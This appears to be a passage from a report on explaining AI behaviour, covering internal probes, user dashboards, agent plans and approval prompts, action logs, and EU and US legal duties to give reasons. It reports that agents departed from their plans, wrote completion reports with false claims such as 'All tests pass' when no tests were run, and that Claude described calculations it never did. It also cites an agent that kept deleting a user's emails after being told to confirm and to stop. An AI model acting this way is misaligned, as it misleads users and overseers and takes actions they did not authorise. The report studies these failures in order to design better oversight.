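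$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + b)}}$$

Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. If the activations are 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, the weights are 1, 2 and 0.5, and the constant is 0, the total is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.4, and the probe's estimate is about 60%. The researchers test the probe on conversations they didn't use to build it.

A probe that passes this test shows that the activations contain information about age, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations, as Anthropic did with the rhyming couplet and when it asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the Dallas case, the researchers found internal activity linked to Texas before Claude answered "Austin". When they replaced it with activity linked to California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This test works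 like the boots check, except that the researchers changed a fact inside the model instead of in the question.

Such methods can also reveal that a model did not do a calculation it described. Claude's written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched its internal activity. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to produce the steps.

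This method was too slow for a help desk to use on every question. In March 2025, Anthropic said researchers needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Outsiders can't apply it to a hosted model, since companies don't normally give them access to the model's activations.

### A dashboard for users

A probe is much quicker to run once it exists, so software can show its estimates during a chat. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this. Its probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open model's activations. A panel beside the chat showed the estimates and updated them during the conversation. Users could also change an estimate, which altered the model's activations, and see how its answers changed.

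In a user study, people liked seeing these estimates. The dashboard helped them notice biased behaviour and made them feel more in control. Feeling in control is weaker evidence than better decisions, as the diet app showed. But unlike an empty explanation, the dashboard gave people something to test. If the shop's assistant suggested cheaper boots, a customer could change its estimate of her income and ask again.

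A user who sees "Age: over 65, 80%" can safely conclude only that the model's activity resembles its activity in chats with people over 65. The estimate may be wrong, and it doesn't show that the company has her age on file or that her age affected the last answer. If she changes the estimate several times and the answers change with it, she can conclude that it affects answers to that question. A suitable label would be "Estimated from activity inside the model. It may be wrong, and it may not have affected this answer."

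A dashboard shows only the attributes for which someone has built a probe. If it has no bar for religion, users may wrongly assume that the model has inferred nothing about their religion. Showing sensitive guesses can also upset users or reveal the guesses to someone looking over their shoulder, so the dashboard should stay closed until the user opens it.

### Putting internal activity into words

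In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed methods intended to describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to take activations as input and answer questions about them. A researcher could ask an activation oracle what a chatbot has inferred about a user without first building a probe for each attribute.

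Other researchers train models to describe their own internal computations. In examples from Pres and colleagues, a model might describe which kinds of text produce a certain internal activity, or why changing that activity would change the answer. Researchers can check these statements by making the change, which gives them correct answers to train the model on. They lack such answers for an ordinary question like "Why 30 days?"

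A language model writes these descriptions, and it can make mistakes or invent details. They are also easier to believe than a bar on a dashboard. "The model assumed that you are a student" reads like a finding, even if it is only one model's guess about another's activations. An expert can use such a sentence as a lead and test it by changing the activations. A lay user can safely conclude only that it's worth checking whether the assumption affected the answer, for example by saying in a new chat that she isn't a student and seeing whether the answer changes. An app that displays the sentence should put a button for this check beside it and run both versions of the prompt several times before reporting a difference.

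## Showing what an agent plans, does and has done

When an assistant only answers questions, an explanation can wait until the user asks for one. But an agent can take actions, such as making a payment, that a later explanation can't undo, so users need some information before it starts and while it works, as well as an account of the result.

Suppose a traveller writes to a booking agent: "Book a return flight from Paris to Lisbon, 12 to 15 May, and a hotel near the congress centre. Keep it under €600." The agent finds a flight for €210 and a hotel for €330, €540 in total, and books the hotel. Before the agent pays for the flight, the airline raises the fare to €285, so the trip would now cost €615.

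### The loop

The model generates each action token by token, as it does an answer. Ordinary software runs it in a loop:

1. The software gives the model the traveller's request, descriptions of the tools and the results so far.
2. The model generates a message to the traveller or a request to use a tool.
3. The software checks a tool request against its permission rules. It then runs the request, blocks it or asks the traveller.
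4. The software records the request and its outcome in the action log and adds the outcome to the context.
5. The software runs the model again. The loop ends when the model generates a closing message, the traveller stops it or the software reaches a limit on time or steps.

| Pass | Request the model generates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for flights | Cheapest fare €210 |
| 2 | Search for hotels | €330, free cancellation until 5 May |
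| 3 | Book the hotel | Confirmed |
| 4 | Book the flight at €210 | Refused, fare now €285 |

On the fifth pass, the model could generate a request to pay €285, a search for another flight or a question to the traveller. The words "under €600" make the payment less likely but can't prevent it. The software can block the payment if a rule in step 3 makes it add up the payments and reject any that would take the total to €600 or more.

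Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A help page shouldn't promise that an agent will ask first unless the software enforces this.

Tool names can mislead too. A tool called "confirm_trip" might also charge a card. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for outside services to offer them, and Yan points out that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description fully cover what it does.

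### Before: the plan, the assumptions and the permissions

Many agents write a plan before they act, when the user can still correct it with little effort. For example, a traveller who sees the plan "book the hotel, then the flight" can ask for the opposite order. But the plan is generated text, and the software doesn't force the agent to follow it.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) measured how often agents depart from their plans. The study used a public collection of 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions that had both a usable plan and a log, agents left an average of 27.7% of the planned steps undone. This figure is approximate because the researchers sorted steps into only six types, such as reading a file or running a command, and used a language model to extract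 the steps from the agents' text. They checked 171 extracted steps by hand and found that the agents hadn't stated 33 of them.

Departing from a plan isn't necessarily a fault. Developers were not measurably more or less likely to later change an agent's code when the agent had departed further from its plan. The booking agent has to change its plan when the €210 fare disappears, and the traveller needs to know about the change.

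Reviewing a plausible plan can also increase misplaced trust, according to research by He and colleagues cited in *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026). Five of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *WAYPOINT* had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could inspect or reverse the result later. That is reasonable for code, but not for actions that can't be reversed, such as buying a non-refundable airline ticket.

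Felder and colleagues then had 16 developers plan one software feature in Waypoint, a tool the researchers had built, and another in the plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Waypoint marks the assumptions and decisions in a plan and lets the developer comment on each. Developers using Waypoint made more requests for tests or evidence than they did in plan mode (20 versus 6) and more corrections to what the software should do (15 versus 7). Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 in plan mode.

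Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan, rating their willingness at 3.88 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.38 for the ordinary plan. Their scores on a quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly, but the quiz had only three questions and could easily miss a real difference. Agents working from Waypoint plans followed 31 of 33 requests made by the developers, compared with 11 of 18 for ordinary plans. This is better evidence for Waypoint than the developers' confidence, though the two sets of requests differed in kind.

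Plans often leave out assumptions, partly because many arise only once the agent is working. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two people noticed.

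The booking agent might assume that the traveller has only hand luggage. The fee for a suitcase could take even the original €540 trip over her limit, so the screen should list this assumption beside the plan and add any others the agent makes later.

Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking. Yan tested permissions for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. Thirty-five people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. A more specific rule, such as "spend up to €600 on this trip", would approve most payments in advance and still stop the €285 ticket.

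### During: the current step and a way to stop

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. They couldn't predict how long a job would take, and one said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One stopped the agent after seeing it look in the wrong folder, but most found the running text impossible to follow.

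The traveller needs a much shorter message, such as "Checking the fare before paying. Hotel booked, flight not paid for." The software should generate this message from recorded events, as with the progress labels for an ordinary reply.

Pu and colleagues also built a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made without asking. The 16 people who tried it noticed gaps in their own instructions, but their mental workload went up.

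An agent can also pause at each important decision. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built a spreadsheet agent called Pista that does this. At each pause, it shows the formula and the cells involved, and the user can ask about that step or change it. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with Pista and one with an agent that made all its changes at once.

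| Average result | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People understood more of what Pista had done and felt more in control, but they completed about the same amount of work. The tool itself pointed out some of the problems. One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check thoroughly, which could reduce the benefit.

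Pausing at every decision suits a spreadsheet that someone has to defend to a manager. The traveller probably doesn't want to approve each search, but she needs a stop button. The inbox incident showed that sending the model a message asking it to stop isn't enough, so the button should prevent the software from running any further requests. Since the button can't recall a payment already on its way, the screen should then show what the agent has completed and what is still uncertain.

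Refusing a single action can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that after one software practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the intended limit. If the traveller refuses the €285 fare, she may want a cheaper flight or no trip at all, so the screen should offer both choices.

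### How carefully people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users approve without reading.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was defending its decision to make automatic review the default, so it had an interest in this comparison. The decline during a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

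Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans and infers from this that users read plans carefully. That may be true, but rejecting a plan can also be the normal way to ask for a change.

Some permission prompts are hard to judge even for users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

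*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A company can easily mistake such approvals for trust. Offering "Always allow" after the tenth approval could remove the last check just when the user has stopped reading.

### Asking about fewer steps

Asking only about consequential steps should leave people with more attention for each. Yan's study tested something close to this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had set, and the other seven went beyond those tasks. One group had to approve every action, a second saw only the ten that a model had picked out, and a third set the four permission rules first.

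| | Every action | Model's selection | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Actions beyond the task blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Fewer prompts did not make people more selective. The gap between the first two groups is small and could be due to chance. The model's selection also included all seven actions beyond the task, whereas a real filter would miss some. People asked about fewer steps took an average of 120 seconds, against 142, but there is no sign here that their judgement improved. A session of 18 prompts may be too short to cause the fatigue that Anthropic describes.

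People who had set their own rules blocked the least, perhaps because they already felt protected, though Yan's data can't confirm this. Some of them also joined later, without random assignment.

Users sometimes welcome actions that go beyond the task. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, while 32% let it buy a $25 lounge pass and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of those who allowed the phone call probably thought it was a good idea.

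### What an approval request should contain

The content of an agent's approval request seems to matter more than the number of requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the full invoice data.

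In a study of 80 people, each of four groups of 20 saw a different kind of request. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
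| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same information, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The consequence statement lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement may therefore make no difference, though it takes little effort to add.

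Stating the consequence in an approval request is less worthwhile when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the rates in the table still hold. With the short description, people would approve five or six unsafe requests and refuse about 80 safe ones. With the consequence stated, they would approve two or three unsafe requests, refuse about 140 safe ones and take roughly twice as long. The extra refusals and time are worthwhile for payments and deletions but not for searches. This is a better reason to ask only about consequential steps than the hope that people will concentrate harder.

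A poor request for the Lisbon flight would be:

> The assistant wants to use book_flight. Allow / Always allow / Deny

The traveller can't see the price, and "Always allow" might cover every later flight. A good request would be:

> The flight now costs €285, up from €210. Buying it brings the trip to €615. You asked for "under €600".
>
> The airline does not refund this ticket. You have also booked a hotel for €330, which you can cancel free until 5 May.
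>
> Buy for €285 / Look for another flight / Stop here

This request states her limit in her own words, the combined cost and what she can undo. It also gives her options beyond yes or no, which participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for. The software should copy the amounts from the tool request and the log, because a model could get them wrong when paraphrasing.

Her approval should cover only what the screen showed. If the fare reaches €310 while she is reading, the software has to get her approval again. Hossain and colleagues recommend a new check whenever the details of an action change after the review.

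### After: the action log and the agent's report

The software writes the action log as it runs each request, while the model writes the agent's report, usually as its closing message. If the traveller leaves before answering the request, the log contains a confirmed hotel booking and a refused flight booking. The report could still read, "Your Lisbon trip is booked and within budget", because the plan was supposed to end that way.

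Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared plans, logs and reports in 2,327 coding sessions. When agents followed their plans, the steps implied by the report tended to match the log. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. The measure is coarse, since a typical report made only four claims, and it can't show why this happens.

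Reports also leave out most of what the agent did, mentioning an average of 9.4% of its actions across 5,115 sessions. That isn't a fault in itself, because a typical session had 59 actions and a report that listed them all would be useless. But someone who reads only the report can't reconstruct what happened. When a language model tried, its reconstructions scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the same study, a language model judged that the log didn't support 35.3% of the claims in reports. The researchers drew no conclusions from this figure because they agreed with only 56% of the 99 judgements they checked by hand. They did find individual reports that said "All tests pass" when the agent had run no tests, or announced a submission that it had never made, but the study doesn't establish how often agents make such false claims.

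The agent's running commentary can also differ from what the agent did, even when it appears in a list of steps. In one Magentic-UI session, according to the on-screen record, the agent had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

A log can show that the hotel confirmed a booking, but not that the hotel is near the congress centre, and raw entries are hard to read. The screen should therefore link each claim in the agent's report to the log entry that supports it and mark any claim that has none. It would mark "I booked your flight" as unsupported, because the log contains only the refused request.

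### Whether better displays help people find errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' two later studies tested ways of reviewing an agent's finished work. In the second, 12 people judged an agent's answers using a flowchart of its steps, a summary with links to evidence, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

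In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's steps and compared this version with the original display. Another 12 people each judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the linked version and 73% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

The published figures also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. It made them quicker when they caught one, at 230 seconds against 271, but it also raised their average confidence when they approved a wrong answer, from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. Green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to that confidence, because the display repeated the agent's own account even when it was wrong.

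Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, report better results on an easier task. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as how long a step took or which files it produced. They got 93% right with AgentGUI, taking 90 seconds per question, and 80% right with an existing dashboard, taking 145 seconds. The dashboard's average would be about 84% without one person who scored 50%. The questions tested whether people could find information when told where to look, which is useful but doesn't show that they would notice a mistake.

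*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement in catching errors. Its tool, Trace2Flow, turns a finished job into a diagram in which each step is a box that users can open. Twenty regular users of agents judged whether jobs had succeeded. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

The diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's shape. In one job, the prompt sent relevant articles to the wrong place, and five of six people noticed with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. The diagram helped less when an agent read a list of old customer reviews but didn't use it to remove duplicates. Two of six people caught that error with the diagram, and none of five caught it without.

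People who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. This may be because more careful people compared more. Every job in the study contained an error, so we can't tell from the results whether the diagram leads people to reject good work. A language model helps draw the diagram and could introduce errors.

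### What small studies can support

Between 8 and 20 people took part in each comparison of these displays. That is enough to show that a problem exists, such as that people can miss an estimated aquarium price. It can also be enough to detect a large difference, such as the one Wu and colleagues found, although the exact size remains uncertain.

The study could not reliably detect small differences. Pista's results varied so much between people that its true effect on completed subtasks could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 20 percentage points to a gain of nearly 30. The study detected no effect of step-by-step review on results, but a company can't conclude from this that there is none.

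In separate studies of Waypoint, Pista and the final display by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people felt readier to proceed, more in control or more confident, but their quiz scores, completed work or correct verdicts barely changed. Because this pattern recurs, designers should distrust tests in which users only say how they feel about an agent. Most participants were developers, students or technology workers, so a company that serves ordinary travellers needs to test its display with such travellers.

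### The traveller's final screen

The evidence favours a final screen that makes comparison easy without requiring the traveller to judge whether the agent's process sounds sensible. For the unfinished trip, the screen could contain four lines.

| | |
|---|---|
| You asked for | Return flight and hotel, 12 to 15 May, under €600 |
| Changed | Hotel booked for €330 |
| Failed | Flight not booked. The fare rose from €210 to €285, and you have paid nothing for it |
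| You can undo | The hotel booking, free until 5 May |

The software can fill in all four from her request and the action log. A link should open the hotel's own confirmation, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The last line needs a deadline and a cost, because an "Undo" button that charges a cancellation fee would be another action that needs her approval.

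## Meeting legal duties to inform and explain

Laws in the EU and the United States can entitle a person to reasons when a lender refuses her a loan. The lender therefore has less choice about what to explain than the booking company, which can decide how much to show on the traveller's final screen.

Most legal duties to explain AI require a company to tell people they are dealing with an AI, give instructions to the organisation that uses the system, or give reasons to a person affected by a decision. Few rules require anyone to explain how a model works. In the EU's AI Act, a provider is the company that offers a system under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one in its work.

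| Rule | Who informs whom | What they must explain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider to users | That they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | How to use a high-risk system and interpret its output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployer to people it makes decisions about | That it uses a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
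| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to an affected person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation to the person whose data it uses | The logic of an automated decision | In force |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to a refused applicant | The principal reasons | In force |

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

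According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty in Article 50(1) covers systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange with people. A notice that AI is in use must appear at the start of the first interaction. A provider can omit it if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the Commission wants companies to interpret this exception narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

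The shop may count as the provider even if another company supplies the model, because the definition includes a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The shop can comply by writing "AI assistant" at the top of the chat. This lets customers know that a person isn't writing the replies, but it doesn't help them judge whether "30 days" is right.

The duty apparently doesn't apply to the clinic's patients, because the AI doesn't communicate with them directly. Their messages come from the receptionist, who approves the assistant's drafts.

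Article 50(2) separately requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The marks are for detection software, so they don't replace a notice on the screen.

### Instructions for the organisation that uses the system

The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text of the rule on instructions for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could reduce it, and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

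A lender could use a statement such as "misreads 8% of handwritten payslips" to decide which applications need a second look. Article 13 requires a description of the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". This seems to allow systems that lack this ability, as long as deployers can still interpret the output and use it properly.

Article 26(11), reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make those decisions. A recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, according to an extract from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

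### The dates after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

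Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that starts using a screening system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for as long as it does not change the design significantly. Lenders and regulators may well disagree about whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change.

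The starting date for Article 86 is harder to determine. *Article 86*, on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that none of its systems are legally high-risk until then. Refusing an explanation on that ground alone would be unwise, because the GDPR may already require one.

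### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR is the EU's general law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to these automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

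In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted "automated decision" broadly. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score counts as one if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by buying the score from someone else.

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerns what people can learn about such a score. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but withheld further details as trade secrets. According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, the information she received showed very good credit standing,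 contradicting the assessment the operator had used.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what the agency should disclose. The expert asked for:

- the data about CK behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

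The CJEU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough for that. Someone given a formula with forty terms still has to find her own values, do the calculation and work out which terms mattered.

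The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data. This resembles the check in which a user changes one fact and asks again. But the explanation must also describe what the agency "actually applied", so a plausible account of how credit scores usually work is not enough.

An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. The formula can therefore help a court check an explanation, even though it is a poor explanation by itself. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

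### What Article 86 adds

The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions, while Article 86 can also apply when a person makes a decision based on an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right.

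A lender could probably describe the main elements of a decision without explaining how its model works. The European Consumer Organisation's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for official guidelines that go further, encouraging deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked and requiring them to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

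### Credit refusals and deceptive claims in the United States

US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of AI decisions, but for decades it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating only that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score does not meet this requirement.

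Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity to excuse not giving specific reasons. A regulator can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute.

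The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial claims, including those about AI. In 2025, the Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general text. By the same reasoning, a company takes a legal risk if it puts the heading "How we decided" above a paragraph that a model wrote after the decision. The Act's ban on deception doesn't require companies to offer explanations, but it applies to any they give.

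New state laws on frontier developers, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require published safety frameworks and incident reports.

### A lender that uses a language model

Suppose a European lender uses an LLM to read applications and bank statements and recommend whether to approve each loan. The model recommends refusing an applicant who earns €2,100 a month and writes, "Existing debts are too high for this income." A loan officer agrees.

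The lender shouldn't simply copy the model's sentence about debts into its letter. It needs better records to state the reasons truthfully, because tests have found that models can leave out what changed their answer when they explain it. The applicant's address might have influenced the recommendation, and the model could still have written about debts because refusal letters often mention them.

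| Record | What the lender can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The full context, including the system prompt and her documents | Which of her data the model received |
| The amounts the model extracted, each linked to a page | What the lender took her income and debts to be |
| The model version, settings and unedited output | What the model recommended |
| The lending rules in force that day | Which requirement she failed |
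| The officer's own notes | Whether a person weighed the case, and on what grounds |

The software's action log can supply much of this, but it won't show why the model made its recommendation. Rerunning the application with lower debts could show whether the debts affected the recommendation, but it could miss another factor, and the commentary on Regulation B doesn't allow a US lender to omit a principal reason.

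A better design limits the model to extracting amounts and has ordinary software apply a written rule. For this applicant, the model extracts monthly repayments of €410, €380 and €150. The total of €940 is 45% of her income, and the lender's limit is 40%. The lender can then write:

> We refused your application because your loan repayments take up 45% of your income. Our limit is 40%. We counted €410 for a car loan, €380 for a credit card and €150 for a personal loan. You would have passed this check with total repayments of €840 or less. An AI system read your bank statements. If an amount is wrong, you can reply to this letter and a loan officer will review the decision.

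The applicant can now see that the "personal loan" is a monthly transfer to her own savings account. Without it, her repayments are €790, or 38% of her income, and she passes. Regulation B's sample form includes the reason "Excessive obligations in relation to income". A US lender could probably use that phrase here, but it would not have helped her find the mistake.

Her legal position in the EU depends partly on how much the officer does. If the software refuses her without human involvement, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply. They probably also apply if the officer approves almost every recommendation without reading it, because the CJEU interpreted them broadly in *SCHUFA*. If the officer really weighs the application, Article 86 of the AI Act is the more likely basis for an explanation, once it takes effect.

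The lender also has to keep the records long enough, because if it deletes them before an applicant can bring a complaint, it may have nothing to support its reasons. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives a minimum of six months for a high-risk system's logs, while Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep consumer application records for 25 months.

### Whether everyone should have a right to an explanation

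BEUC argues that people can't detect mistakes or discrimination, or use their right to complain, without knowing how a company reached its decision. It also expects that companies will avoid unfair criteria if they may have to disclose them. The lending case supports the first argument because the applicant couldn't have corrected the error if the letter hadn't listed the amounts.

Critics doubt that such a right works in practice. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) notes that scholars have pointed to how complex AI models are and how hard it is to explain their processes clearly. The CJEU says complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain. That gives lenders a good reason to choose a simpler system, but it doesn't give anyone a reliable way to find out why an LLM produced a particular answer.

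Companies also worry that explanations will reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. Confidential review by a court can protect secrets. Gaming is a problem for fraud checks, but a lender has little reason to object if applicants respond to its explanation by paying off debts.

A broader right could also produce many explanations that are plausible but not faithful. If companies had to explain every AI output, the cheapest way to comply would be to have a model write the reasons, and most recipients couldn't check them. Regulators would also still need records of many decisions to tell whether a lender treats groups differently, because one person's explanation can't show that.

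The case for a right to reasons is therefore strongest for decisions that seriously affect people and that they can contest, such as a refused loan. The case for requiring reasons for every chatbot answer is weak, since a link to a source is usually more useful there. If legislators extend the right, they should include access to the data and records behind the decision, because a statement of reasons alone is easy to generate and hard to check.

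## Testing whether the explanation worked

The lender's letter gave the applicant what she needed to find the mistake. A company can write an equally clear letter that helps nobody. To find out whether its explanation works, it has to see what people do with it, because rereading the text isn't enough.

### Setting up a test

Suppose the shop wants to put a short explanation under each answer about returns. It can test the idea in five steps.

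1. Fix the decision to improve. Here, customers decide whether to act on the stated return period or open the policy first. The shop should write this down before the test, together with the result that would make it drop the explanation. Otherwise, it will probably find something that improved.
2. Include answers known to be wrong, preferably mistakes the assistant has really made. Use invented orders, so that no customer misses a real deadline. The test needs correct answers too. In a field study, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), ignoring a correct suggestion from ChatGPT led students to wrong quiz answers more often than following an incorrect one did.
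3. Assign people at random to see the same answers with or without the explanation. A third group could see the cheapest alternative, such as a link to the policy.
4. Record what people do before asking what they think. Let them accept the answer, reject it or say that they would check, and pay a little for each right decision. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped people from admitting that they didn't know. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, so an unpaid test may make customers look more careless than they are with their own money.
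5. Repeat the test after some weeks with the same people and new questions. People may stop reading a panel that appears under every answer, and they may forget a lesson.

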